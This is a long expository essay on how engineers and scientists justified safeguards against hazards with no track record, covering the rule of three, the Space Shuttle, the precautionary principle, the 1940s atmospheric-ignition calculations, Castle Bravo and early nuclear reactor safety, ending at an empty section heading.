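# Engineering precaution against hazards that had never been observed

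## Hazards without a track record, and how a safeguard can be justified

When Apollo 11 returned in July 1969, NASA sealed Neil Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin and Michael Collins in a converted travel trailer aboard the aircraft carrier USS Hornet in case they had brought germs back from the Moon. Nobody had ever seen a lunar germ, and *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001) recounts that most scientists thought none existed.

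A hazard without a track record is a possible harm that has never occurred, so nobody can count how often it does. Lunar germs were one example. Physicists building the first atomic bomb faced another when they asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Biologists in the 1970s worried that bacteria with recombined DNA might escape and spread disease, and companies now promise safeguards against harms that no AI system has yet caused.

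If a rare hazard has happened before, its probability can be estimated from past cases. Airliners make about 100,000 commercial flights a day, and the philosopher Huw Price (2023) estimates in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that there are about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one in ten million flights. An airline can use that rate in its planning, and a regulator can check whether a new rule lowers it. The standard terms are given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Precautionary Principles*. Under "risk", the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities; under "uncertainty", the outcomes are known but usable probabilities are missing; under "ignorance", even the list of outcomes is incomplete. Air travel falls under risk. Lunar germs fell under uncertainty and partly under ignorance, since nobody could list what an unknown organism might do.

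### Expected loss and upper bounds

The usual way to compare an unlikely disaster with a likely accident is by expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive comes to

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths.

A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive carries an expected loss of a few thousand lives, comparable to a large earthquake. The expected loss is far greater if future people count. *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, cites estimates of between 10¹³ and 10⁵⁴ future people. Even at the lowest estimate, the same chance amounts to ten million expected deaths. Whether a society should treat a tiny chance of losing everyone like the certain loss of a few thousand people is a separate question,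 though the physicist Adrian Kent argued in 2000 that nobody would permit an experiment sure to kill the expected number.

The multiplication requires a probability. For a harm that has never happened, the best available figure is often an upper bound rather than an estimate. If the argument for the bound is sound, the true probability is no higher than that figure.

The simplest upper bound on the probability of a disaster comes from a record without one. If each trial has the same unknown probability p of disaster and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three. If the true probability were any higher, n trials without disaster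 would occur less than 5% of the time.

Drug regulators rely on the rule of three. If a side effect does not appear among 300 trial patients, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is 3/300, or 1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety methods, warns that the absence of a side effect from trials does not show that the drug cannot cause it.

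The Space Shuttle shows how little a short record proves. It had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger broke up in January 1986. By the rule of three, that record could not exclude a loss rate of 12.5% (just under 12% by the exact formula), or one loss in every eight or nine flights. NASA's managers put the figure at 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official accident report, pointed out that at those odds one could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. To support the managers' figure from clean flights alone, NASA would have needed 300,000 of them by the same rule, or more than 800 years of daily launches. Those flights would also have had to take place under similar conditions. Challenger launched after a freezing night had stiffened the rubber seals in its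 boosters, and launches in warm weather were poor evidence of how the seals would perform in the cold.

People who want to be careful sometimes use the upper bound as their estimate when making a decision. Winkler, Smith and Fryback show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that this can backfire. Suppose an established operation kills 2% of patients and a new one has killed none of its first 100. The upper bound for the new operation is 3%, so a hospital that used bounds as estimates would stay with the old one, although nothing in the data suggests that the new one is worse. Winkler and colleagues prefer candid estimates to conservative ones. They recommend writing down a prior (a probability distribution that reflects everything else known about the matter) and updating it with the observed record. No prior is neutral, so people still have to choose one. After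 24 clean flights, one standard "know-nothing" prior gives an average failure probability of 3.8% and another gives 2%.

When nobody has yet done the activity that carries the hazard, n is zero. The formula then divides by zero, and every probability from 0 to 1 fits the record equally well.

### Five ways of justifying a decision

Without past events to count, people have justified a safeguard, or going ahead without one, in five ways: calculating from theory, comparing the hazard with nature, drawing analogies with known harms, relying on expert judgement, and containing the hazard whatever its probability.

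The Manhattan Project physicists could hardly test by experiment whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but they knew enough nuclear physics to calculate whether such a fire could sustain itself. The result of a calculation is reliable only if the theory applies to the case and the arithmetic is correct, and the chance of an error in either may be larger than the tiny probability calculated.

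Comparison with nature is the argument that similar events have already happened naturally many times without disaster. In 1999, physicists reviewing a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory pointed to the Moon, which has survived constant bombardment by cosmic rays. The argument works only if the natural events match the artificial one in every respect that bears on the disaster, and if someone could have noticed a disaster had one occurred. The second condition matters because, even if cosmic rays had destroyed most inhabited planets, observers on the surviving ones would still find their own planet intact.

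One way to estimate a hazard's probability is to use the failure rate of something similar. For the Shuttle's boosters, the range safety officer Louis Ullian reviewed nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121 failures, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that special care might achieve better than 1 in 100, but he doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew. The Shuttle later flew 135 missions and lost two, one because of a booster failure, a record close to the estimates from analogy and far from 1 in 100,000. This method requires known cases that share the feared cause of failure. Solid-fuel rockets have much in common with one another, but it is much less clear what a lunar germ would have had in common with influenza.

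When there is no adequate theory of a hazard and no record of similar hazards to count, the remaining option is expert judgement. The biochemist Paul Berg, who chaired the committee on recombinant DNA in 1974, recalled that its members privately expected little or no risk but that nobody could say the risk was zero. Such judgement requires experts who have relevant experience and no stake in the answer. The Shuttle programme had the experts, but its engineers' risk estimates of about 1 in 100 still differed a thousandfold from its managers' estimates. Drawing on this episode, Price advises listening to the experts, as far as one can identify them, expecting them to bring unwelcome news, and distrusting attacks on them from people whose plans they threaten. He also concedes that the Challenger engineers had designed the part they warned about; for most novel hazards, nobody has that sort of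 authority.

The last approach, containment, doesn't require a probability. It uses physical or biological barriers to keep a possibly dangerous thing from getting out, and people can build these however slim the odds. NASA did so for Apollo after telling Congress that the chance of bringing back deadly material was "one in a hundred million". Containment does require a barrier that would hold against the feared hazard, at a price someone will pay. It is hard to establish that a barrier would hold against an organism that nobody has.

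### The precautionary principle and the cost of precaution

The precautionary principle is the best-known general rule for acting before the evidence is conclusive. The United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) gives a mild version, which says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In 1998, a meeting of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists at Wingspread, Wisconsin, adopted a stronger version. It says that people should take precautions even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes an activity bears the burden of proof.

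Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong form of the principle gives no direction, because every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk. A regulator who withholds a new drug until its safety is beyond doubt protects patients from side effects but leaves them with the disease, so the principle forbids both approving the drug and withholding it. Sunstein thinks the principle looks usable only because people focus on one danger and overlook the others, which they do partly because they believe nature is benign and ignore how probable a bad outcome is. Other critics listed by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stress money spent on insignificant risks, benefits forgone, and the loss of the trial and error that makes technology safer.

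Noah Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, answers that the principle shifts the burden of proof, so that firms must study the dangers of their products before harm occurs, and that it does not require eliminating all risk or ignoring trade-offs. This is a fair reply for a chemical, which a firm can test, but it is weaker for a hazard that no test can safely reveal, because demanding proof may then amount to a ban.

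Some philosophers have tried to turn precaution into an exact rule. The obvious candidate is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied without restrictions, it gives bad advice. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Stephen Gardiner therefore confined the rule to cases where probabilities are unavailable or very insecure, where people care little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, where the rejected options could end in something unacceptable, and where the feared outcomes are realistic. For a new technology, the condition about gains is usually the disputed one, because the technology's backers care a great deal about those gains.

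Price offers a sliding scale instead: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. If a society will tolerate an expected loss of L deaths from a project whose worst case would kill N people, the probability of that case must stay below L/N. With L = 1, the limit is one in a hundred for N = 100 and one in 8 billion for N = 8 billion. Hospitals already behave this way when they admit many people with harmless chest pain to avoid missing a heart attack. For the same reason, Price puts a heavier burden of proof on those who would dismiss a catastrophic risk than on those who raise it. He suggests the airline rate, one in ten million, as a very crude ceiling for AI that might threaten the species. That rate still implies 800 expected deaths, and it is a hundred million times higher than the limit Kent proposed for the risk of extinction.

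The sliding scale only partly answers the objection from cost. People can use it to decide which dangers to investigate seriously, and investigating costs little. It does not help them decide how much to spend after that, or what to do when the precaution could itself cause a catastrophe. It also needs a minimum standard of plausibility, or anyone could claim attention for an invented danger by making it big enough. Defenders of precaution generally accept such a standard and ask for scientific grounds to think the harm is possible, even when nobody can say how probable it is.

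### What a quiet outcome proves

If a safeguard is installed and no disaster follows, the hazard may have been absent, the safeguard may have worked, or people may have been lucky. The outcome alone does little to separate these explanations. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the hazard is real, a 50% chance that the safeguard would stop a real hazard, and a 50% chance of escaping disaster by luck if the safeguard fails. The probability of no disaster is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.975. Seeing no disaster should lower the estimated chance that the hazard was real from 10% to only about 7.7%, so it is weak evidence that the safeguard was a waste of money.

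Other evidence is needed to tell these readings apart. One option is to look for the hazard directly, as the Apollo biologists did when they tested the lunar samples and found nothing that could cause disease. That result settled very little about the safeguard, and Carter considers it still debatable whether the laboratory could have contained a deadly germ. Another is to look for near misses, which are the usual sign that luck is preventing accidents. On several Shuttle flights before Challenger, hot gas had eroded the booster seals. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. In Russian roulette, he wrote, "the first shot got off safely is little comfort for the next". He also found that each success had made reviewers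 a little less strict about the following flight, so misreading accident-free flights had weakened the safeguard.

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Steffen Foss Hansen and Tickner, examines how often warnings turn out to be unfounded. They wrote it for the European Environment Agency, most of whose case studies concern the opposite mistake, ignoring an early warning. Of 88 cases said to be false alarms, only four were clearly false alarms, according to PreventionWeb's summary of the agency's report. This counts against the belief that precaution mostly guards against hazards that don't exist. But the other 84 were not necessarily real dangers, since a case that was still undecided would not count as a clear false alarm.

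### Early action on novel risks

A track record of precaution itself would help, and AI Impacts went looking for one in *Examples of early action on risks*. Its starting point was a suggestion that work on AI safety has an unpromising combination of features which very few successful efforts share. If that is right, it matters whether people have seldom made such efforts or have made them and failed. The search used six traits:

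- Novelty: the predicted event is unlike problems seen before.
- Low scientific concern: highly credentialed scientists are not very worried.
- Complex prediction: the forecast rests on more than, say, the basic physics of climate change.
- Specificity of solution: the response is of little use if the problem never arrives.
- Low feedback: people get one attempt, with few chances to learn whether it is working.
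- Early action: work begins fifteen years or more before the expected event.

There are few good examples of precautions against a hazard that had never been observed. One of the better ones is that of the physicist Leó Szilárd, who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, before anyone had discovered fission, and in 1936 persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret because of its implications for bombs. Most of his colleagues took no interest for at least five years. The first atomic bombs came eleven years after the patent, though AI Impacts thinks Szilárd may well have expected a longer wait. H. G. Wells had already described atomic weapons in a 1914 novel, but the novel hardly counts as a specific solution.

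The list is more useful as a set of questions than as a definition that every case must fully meet. The first formal warning about lunar organisms came in 1960, only nine years before the landing, and the Brookhaven physicists published their review about a year before their collider started up. AI itself no longer fits every item on the list. Price observes that by 2023 many of the field's leading scientists were among those raising the alarm.

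## Whether an atomic bomb could set the air on fire, 1942–1946

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer met with a small group of physicists at Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb might be made. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a bigger weapon, in which the heat of an atomic bomb would make deuterium (heavy hydrogen) fuse. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled that Teller walked into the office one day and asked what such a bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei can also release energy by fusing, so a bomb that could ignite deuterium might also ignite the atmosphere.

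Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take a train to Michigan to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago branch of the bomb project and was on holiday at a lake there. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the visit to that same summer, which fits Bethe's memory, but Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* puts it a year later. According to Compton's memoir, the two men concluded that they needed to do more work to be sure the air would not burn.

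Bethe, meanwhile, did the calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. At Los Alamos, Teller asked Emil Konopinski to study the problem more fully.

No barrier could have contained a burning atmosphere, so the only safeguard was not to explode the bomb. The decision to go ahead therefore rested on theory alone. The theoretical work cost almost no money because it required only the time of a few physicists.

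### How nitrogen might burn

Atomic nuclei carry positive charge and repel one another. Two nuclei of nitrogen-14, the common form, must collide with about 8.6 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy to overcome this repulsion, although quantum mechanics allows a few to fuse with less. The most energetic of the relevant reactions produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which share up to 17.7 MeV of kinetic energy. Burning a carbon atom in a fire releases about 4 electronvolts, roughly four million times less.

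The fragments from each fusion reaction would strike neighbouring nuclei and heat them. The burning would spread if enough of those neighbours fused in turn, but it would die out if the hot air lost energy faster than fusion supplied it.

The surviving calculation is in Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They compared the energy gained by fusion with the energy lost as radiation, at every temperature that might matter. When they did not know a quantity, they deliberately chose a value that exaggerated the danger.

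The gain was the harder half, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Physicists express this as a cross-section, the target area that one nucleus presents to another, in units called barns (10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Konopinski and his colleagues took 2 barns, roughly the full geometric size of the nuclei, so that every collision close enough to touch would count as a fusion. They also credited every fusion with the full 17.7 MeV, though many would release less, and let all of that energy go first into heating nuclei. The gain per nucleus is then proportional to

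N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV,

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (about 4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the cross-section, v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and the brackets mean an average over all the speeds found at a given temperature. They ran the calculation twice. In one version the cross-section stayed at 2 barns however slowly the nuclei moved. In the other it fell away below the 8.6 MeV barrier, as George Gamow's theory of quantum tunnelling predicts.

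The heated air loses energy through its electrons. At these temperatures the electrons are free of their atoms, and the nuclei pass energy to them in collisions. An electron deflected by a nucleus emits X-rays called bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry energy away. The three physicists calculated the electron temperature at which the electrons would radiate energy as fast as they received it, and used it to find the rate of loss.

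They called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain.

When the factor is above 1, the air cools and the reaction stops. At lower temperatures the factor is in the thousands, because few nuclei have enough energy to fuse. It falls as the air gets hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at a nuclear temperature just above 10 MeV (a little over 100 billion degrees).

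### Why a bomb could not get there

The narrow safety factor of 1.6 applies only to air at 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the air around a bomb at about one million degrees.

Heating a speck of air to the required temperature would not be enough either. An alpha particle from the reaction travels about 57 metres through air before it stops, so a smaller fireball would lose the very particles that were supposed to keep it hot. A sphere of air 57 metres in radius contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV each has on average 15 MeV of energy of motion, which makes

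4 × 10³¹ × 15 MeV = 6 × 10³² MeV,

or about 23,000 megatons of TNT, before counting anything for the electrons. The first atomic bomb released about 0.02 megatons. Konopinski and his colleagues reckoned, moreover, that at most about 1% of a fission bomb's energy would go into heating the air in this way. They conceded that a deuterium bomb might be more dangerous, since less of its energy turns into radiation inside the bomb.

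A further argument applied to bombs far larger than any then planned. In a very large fireball, X-rays collide with hot electrons before escaping and so carry off still more energy. This loss would quench the burning within a distance that is short compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

The factor of 1.6 is also pessimistic because it assumes a high cross-section for nitrogen. If the real cross-section were half that, the gain would halve and the factor would double to 3.2. They also checked other reactions, including protons striking nitrogen in the steam that an explosion might raise over the sea, and found that these could not add much.

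### The caveats, and the date

The report ends less confidently than its calculations might suggest. It says that some "less simple mode of burning" might still sustain itself in the atmosphere, and that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might do worldwide harm through its shock and radioactivity. It calls further work highly desirable because the argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis.

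LA-602 is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the first test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945, so it cannot show exactly what the physicists knew when they went ahead. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, which remains unpublished, and Bethe insisted that the matter was "absolutely clear" before the test. Teller was a little less sure. In October 1945 he wrote to Enrico Fermi that there was not the remotest chance of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air, but that in his opinion the risk had been greater at Trinity, when the conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was then trying to reassure people about the hydrogen bomb, which gave him a reason to make the Trinity bomb look riskier.

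Nobody at the test site seems to have been seriously afraid. Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the air would catch fire, to relieve the tension. Bethe was worried about whether the initiator, a part he had helped to design, would work at all. The length of the flash startled James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, and he thought for a moment that the atmosphere really had caught fire.

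### Bethe's argument from the stars

The fear came back in early 1946, when the US Navy planned to explode a bomb under water at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in high-pressure physics, wrote to Bethe that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He worried most about how the public would react if scientists turned out to have gambled on a flimsy argument.

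Bethe's article in the *Bulletin* appeared that March, five months before LA-602. He started from the temperature a bomb could actually produce rather than the worst imaginable one. At about a million degrees, the air or water around a bomb is much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, which he put at 20 million. Stars contain the same common elements as air and water, and take millions or billions of years to burn them. The Sun keeps burning only because its bulk traps its radiation. A small pocket of hot water would lose its heat to the surrounding water far too quickly. Bethe calculated that even at 20 million degrees, the most likely reactions would fall short of replacing that heat by a factor of at least 10²⁶.

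The difference between 10²⁶ and 1.6 is due mostly to temperature. Popular accounts tend to repeat 1.6, which applies to conditions that no bomb can create.

Bethe offered the comparison with stars only as supporting evidence, because estimates of the temperature inside a star themselves come from theory. He relied more on the fact that the collisions in question were less energetic than those physicists normally studied in the laboratory. New phenomena tend to appear at higher energies, and Gamow's theory had always held in low-energy experiments with light nuclei. The main danger he saw was an undiscovered resonance, a particular energy at which nuclei react unusually readily. He put the strongest possible resonance into the calculation, and the result still fell many powers of ten short of ignition. Even so, he wanted a detailed new check before the test of any improved bomb.

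### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck put a number on the risk. In *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, she reported that Compton had decided not to proceed if the chance of catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure came out slightly lower. Compton told her, she wrote, that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives. Writers on AI now cite the figure as a precedent for setting a limit on risk. (Horgan gives it as one in three million, which would be nine times stricter, but other accounts of Buck's article agree on three in a million.)

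After the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived Buck's story in the *Bulletin* in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Kent asked him again in 2000, through an intermediary, and Bethe answered that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large" (Kent 2003, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*).

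Both accounts have weaknesses. Buck's rests on a single magazine article by someone with no scientific training. Nautilus points out that many of Compton's quotations in it match his 1956 memoir almost word for word, which casts doubt on how much of the interview took place. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he never seems to have corrected a story that made him look as if he had gambled with humanity. That is reasonable, but people often leave inaccurate stories uncorrected. Bethe knew the physics at first hand, but he was guessing at what Compton had been thinking. He also said that Compton had never seen his calculation or Konopinski's, and if that is right, it is unclear which calculation could have come out "slightly less" than the limit.

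LA-602 doesn't support Buck's account either. Kent found no estimate of the risk in it, and no result from which anyone could derive one. Its safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio of two energy rates and cannot be converted into a probability of disaster. Most likely, Compton did have a limit in mind at some point, and nobody ever calculated a probability to compare with it.

Soon after the war, Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. He later called it "impossible", which describes the reaction on the assumption that the physics is right. That leaves out argument error, the chance that a safety argument is itself wrong. In 1945 that chance was not zero, because the key cross-section was a guess, though a pessimistic one. Compton's figure makes more sense as a limit on the chance of such an error than as a statement about nitrogen.

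### Measurements and bigger bombs

In the 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee carried out the experiments that LA-602 had called for. It built an accelerator that could fire nitrogen nuclei at nitrogen and oxygen nuclei at oxygen, and Alexander Zucker and others measured how often they fused. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the measurements. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion was less likely than the geometric cross-section implied, so the 1946 assumption was conservative. By then the question mattered more, because hydrogen bombs release up to a thousand times as much energy as the first atomic bombs.

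Dudley's article prompted another round of checking. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, a letter he wrote as director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, describes a computer calculation with assumptions even harsher than Konopinski's:

- For air, his staff set the nitrogen cross-section at five times the geometric value above the barrier and held it at 1 barn far below, then released 375 megatons in a fraction of a microsecond. The reaction stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the bomb.
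- For the sea, they assumed more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium and a 500-megaton source. Fusion added 0.006%. The burning failed to spread even in pure heavy water.

Batzel also reported that newer measurements near the barrier showed nitrogen fusion falling off at lower energies as Gamow's theory predicts. Weapons laboratories have an interest in this answer, but anyone with an accelerator can repeat the measurements.

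In 1979 two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated what it would take to ignite an ocean. They found that it would require seawater with about twenty times its actual deuterium and a bomb of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, released about 50 megatons.

That explosion did not ignite the air, and neither did any of the roughly 500 other nuclear tests in the atmosphere. This record is the weakest evidence of safety, though people usually mention it first. By the rule of three, 500 tests without ignition exclude only a risk above 0.6% per test, and no one would have survived an ignition to count it. The measured cross-sections are much stronger evidence because they test the least certain premise of the 1946 calculation.

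### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded the hydrogen bomb Castle Bravo at Bikini. Its designers had calculated a yield of about 6 megatons. It produced 15, according to a caption the *Bulletin* added when it republished Bethe's 1950 article on the hydrogen bomb. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* collects press reports from the time that put the expected yield at 4 to 6 megatons and the actual yield at about 14. Fallout spread much further than planned and sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

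Bravo's designers misjudged its fuel, a compound of deuterium and lithium. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, it produces tritium, which fuses very easily with deuterium. Most of the lithium in Bravo was the heavier lithium-7, which the designers treated as inert. But a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 apart, producing tritium and another neutron, so the bomb had far more usable fuel than they had calculated.

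Bravo's designers wanted a best estimate of the yield, and they overlooked a reaction, which in effect set its contribution to zero. Konopinski and his colleagues wanted to know whether a fire could spread at all, and they assumed the maximum value for a reaction they had not measured. The second method is much safer, but it protects only against wrong values for the reactions included in the calculation, not against leaving one out. Wiescher and Langanke note that LA-602 also left out a reaction, in which a bomb's own neutrons turn nitrogen-14 into carbon-14. That reaction releases far too little energy to spread a fire, but it helped double the share of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere by the 1960s.

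A mistake the size of Bravo's would have mattered in LA-602. If the true energy gain had been 2.5 times the assumed one, the safety factor at 10 MeV would have fallen from 1.6 to 0.64, and on paper the air would have burned. The Bravo team had eight more years of research and earlier fusion tests to draw on and was still wrong by a factor of 2.5, so a margin of 1.6 in this branch of physics gives very little assurance by itself. The conclusion was safe because the fire would need a temperature about 100,000 times higher than a bomb can produce. That gap could absorb several mistakes of Bravo's size at once, and no plausible error in a cross-section could close it.

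## Nuclear reactor accidents: safeguards designed before the first disaster

The designers of Castle Bravo overlooked one reaction in one fuel. Engineers planning nuclear power stations in the same years had to anticipate every way in which thousands of pumps, valves, pipes and switches might fail together, with very few past failures to learn from.

A few small reactors had accidents. Some fuel melted in a reactor at Chalk River in Canada in 1952 and in an experimental reactor in Idaho in 1955. In 1957 a British military reactor at Windscale, which made plutonium for bombs, caught fire and spread radioactive iodine over nearby farms. But no power reactor had yet melted and harmed people living nearby. In *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a paper for a 1955 conference in Geneva, McCullough, Mills and Teller noted that no runaway reactor had killed anyone so far and attributed this to luck.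 Rogers McCullough chaired the committee that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) on reactor hazards. Edward Teller, who had first raised the fear of a burning atmosphere, was a member.

### Heat that nobody can switch off

The danger in a power reactor comes from its fission products, the radioactive fragments left when uranium atoms split. McCullough and colleagues estimated that a reactor producing 250,000 kilowatts of heat, small by later standards, would a day after it shut down still hold as much radioactivity as 300 tons of radium. A power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb, because too little of its uranium is the kind that bombs need.

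The fragments keep giving off heat after the chain reaction has stopped. The 1955 paper gives a rule for how much:

heat after shutdown = 0.07 × normal power × t^(−0.2),

where t is the time since shutdown in seconds. After one second the reactor still produces 7% of its normal heat, or 17,500 kilowatts. After 100,000 seconds, about 28 hours, it still produces 1,750 kilowatts. If the cooling fails, this heat alone can melt the fuel, so operators have to go on cooling a reactor long after they have turned it off.

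A reactor could also run away, meaning the chain reaction grows faster than anyone can respond. Rising heat slows the reaction in most designs but speeds it up in a few, and McCullough and colleagues thought these "autocatalytic" reactors particularly dangerous.

### Distance, buildings and spare pumps

The simplest safeguard was to build reactors far from people, but this was often uneconomic because the electricity had to reach customers. McCullough's committee therefore pressed for a gas-tight building around the reactor. It reasoned that neither a runaway nor a meltdown would do much mechanical damage beyond the reactor's shielding, so an intact building could hold in the fission products. The 1955 paper also proposed standby cooling, which might use gravity, pumps with their own power supply, or pipe connections through which firefighters could force in water.

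These ideas grew into a practice called defence in depth, which uses several barriers, each of which should work even when another has failed. Sealed metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel and its pipes hold the tubes and the cooling water, and a containment building encloses all of it. If a pipe breaks, emergency core cooling pumps in more water.

Designers based the building's strength on the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident that experts considered believable. For a water-cooled reactor, this was usually the sudden rupture of the largest cooling pipe, and the building had to withstand the steam released. The method did not require anyone to estimate a numerical probability, although calling an accident "credible" involved an unstated judgement about how likely it was. The method also encouraged people to assume that a plant that could survive the largest break could survive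 a smaller one.

McCullough told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether the hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment". The AEC had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and the two jobs soon conflicted. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes an application by a group of utilities to build an advanced type of reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. McCullough's committee reported that too little was known to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The AEC refused to publish the report and approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the group answer the safety questions before starting the reactor. In 1966, after the reactor had started, a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and some of the fuel melted, but nobody outside the plant was hurt.

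### WASH-740 and the one-in-a-million guess

Private insurers would cover each reactor for up to $60 million, far more than they offered any other industry, but manufacturers and utilities wanted more. Congress was considering a government guarantee and needed to know how bad an accident could be. The AEC answered in *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), known by its report number, WASH-740.

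Analysts for the Brookhaven report (WASH-740) assumed a 500-megawatt (thermal) reactor at a typical site. In their worst case, the reactor suddenly lost its coolant, and both the emergency cooling and the containment then failed, according to Wellock (2021) in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the estimate as up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. Congress set the government's share of the insurance at $500 million, a figure that Walker and Wellock say Senator Clinton Anderson chose rather arbitrarily. Including private insurance, total coverage was one-twelfth of the worst-case property damage.

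For the probability, the AEC polled experts, who put it at around one in a million per reactor per year. The expected loss would then be

3,400 × 0.000001 = 0.0034 deaths per reactor-year,

or one death every three years from a hundred reactors. The AEC conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact probability. The worst case was an upper bound on the damage, worked out from assumptions that anyone could inspect, but the one in a million was only an opinion.

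In 1965 the AEC tried to replace that opinion with a calculation, and the attempt went badly. Reactors had grown, so the estimated worst case rose to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage. One contractor, working from limited operating data, could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. A second estimate, which combined judgement with failure data, put the odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. Across both estimates, the highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 20 trillion. The AEC's staff called the estimates useless, and the agency left the update unpublished until 1973, when a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue.

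### The China syndrome

In 1966, experts reviewing two large new plants realised that the core of such a reactor, once melted, might burn through its steel vessel and then breach the containment. This became known as the "China syndrome", after a joke that the core would melt all the way to China. Defence in depth relied in part on the emergency cooling and the containment being independent barriers, but the experts now saw that if the cooling failed, the containment might fail as a result.

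Some of the AEC's advisers wanted stronger containment. General Electric, which made reactors, preferred to add enough backup to the emergency cooling that a meltdown would no longer be credible, and one of its executives mocked the AEC's "almost mystical belief" in containment. The AEC mostly took the industry's side. A 1965 draft of its design rules required the containment building to hold even if emergency cooling failed completely, but the 1967 version required only a "substantial margin". The agency also moved research money from studying how molten cores behave to testing emergency cooling. General Electric was right that small mishaps could lead to serious accidents, which the regulators were slow to accept.

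Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, saw that the AEC could no longer argue that the containment would hold in every case. It now had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very unlikely, which required a probability. The staff adopted an informal target of one in a million per year for a major accident (the figure planners later chose for Mars samples) and one in 10 million for any single cause. By the rule of three, confirming the stricter figure from experience would take 30 million reactor-years without an accident.

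### Event trees and fault trees

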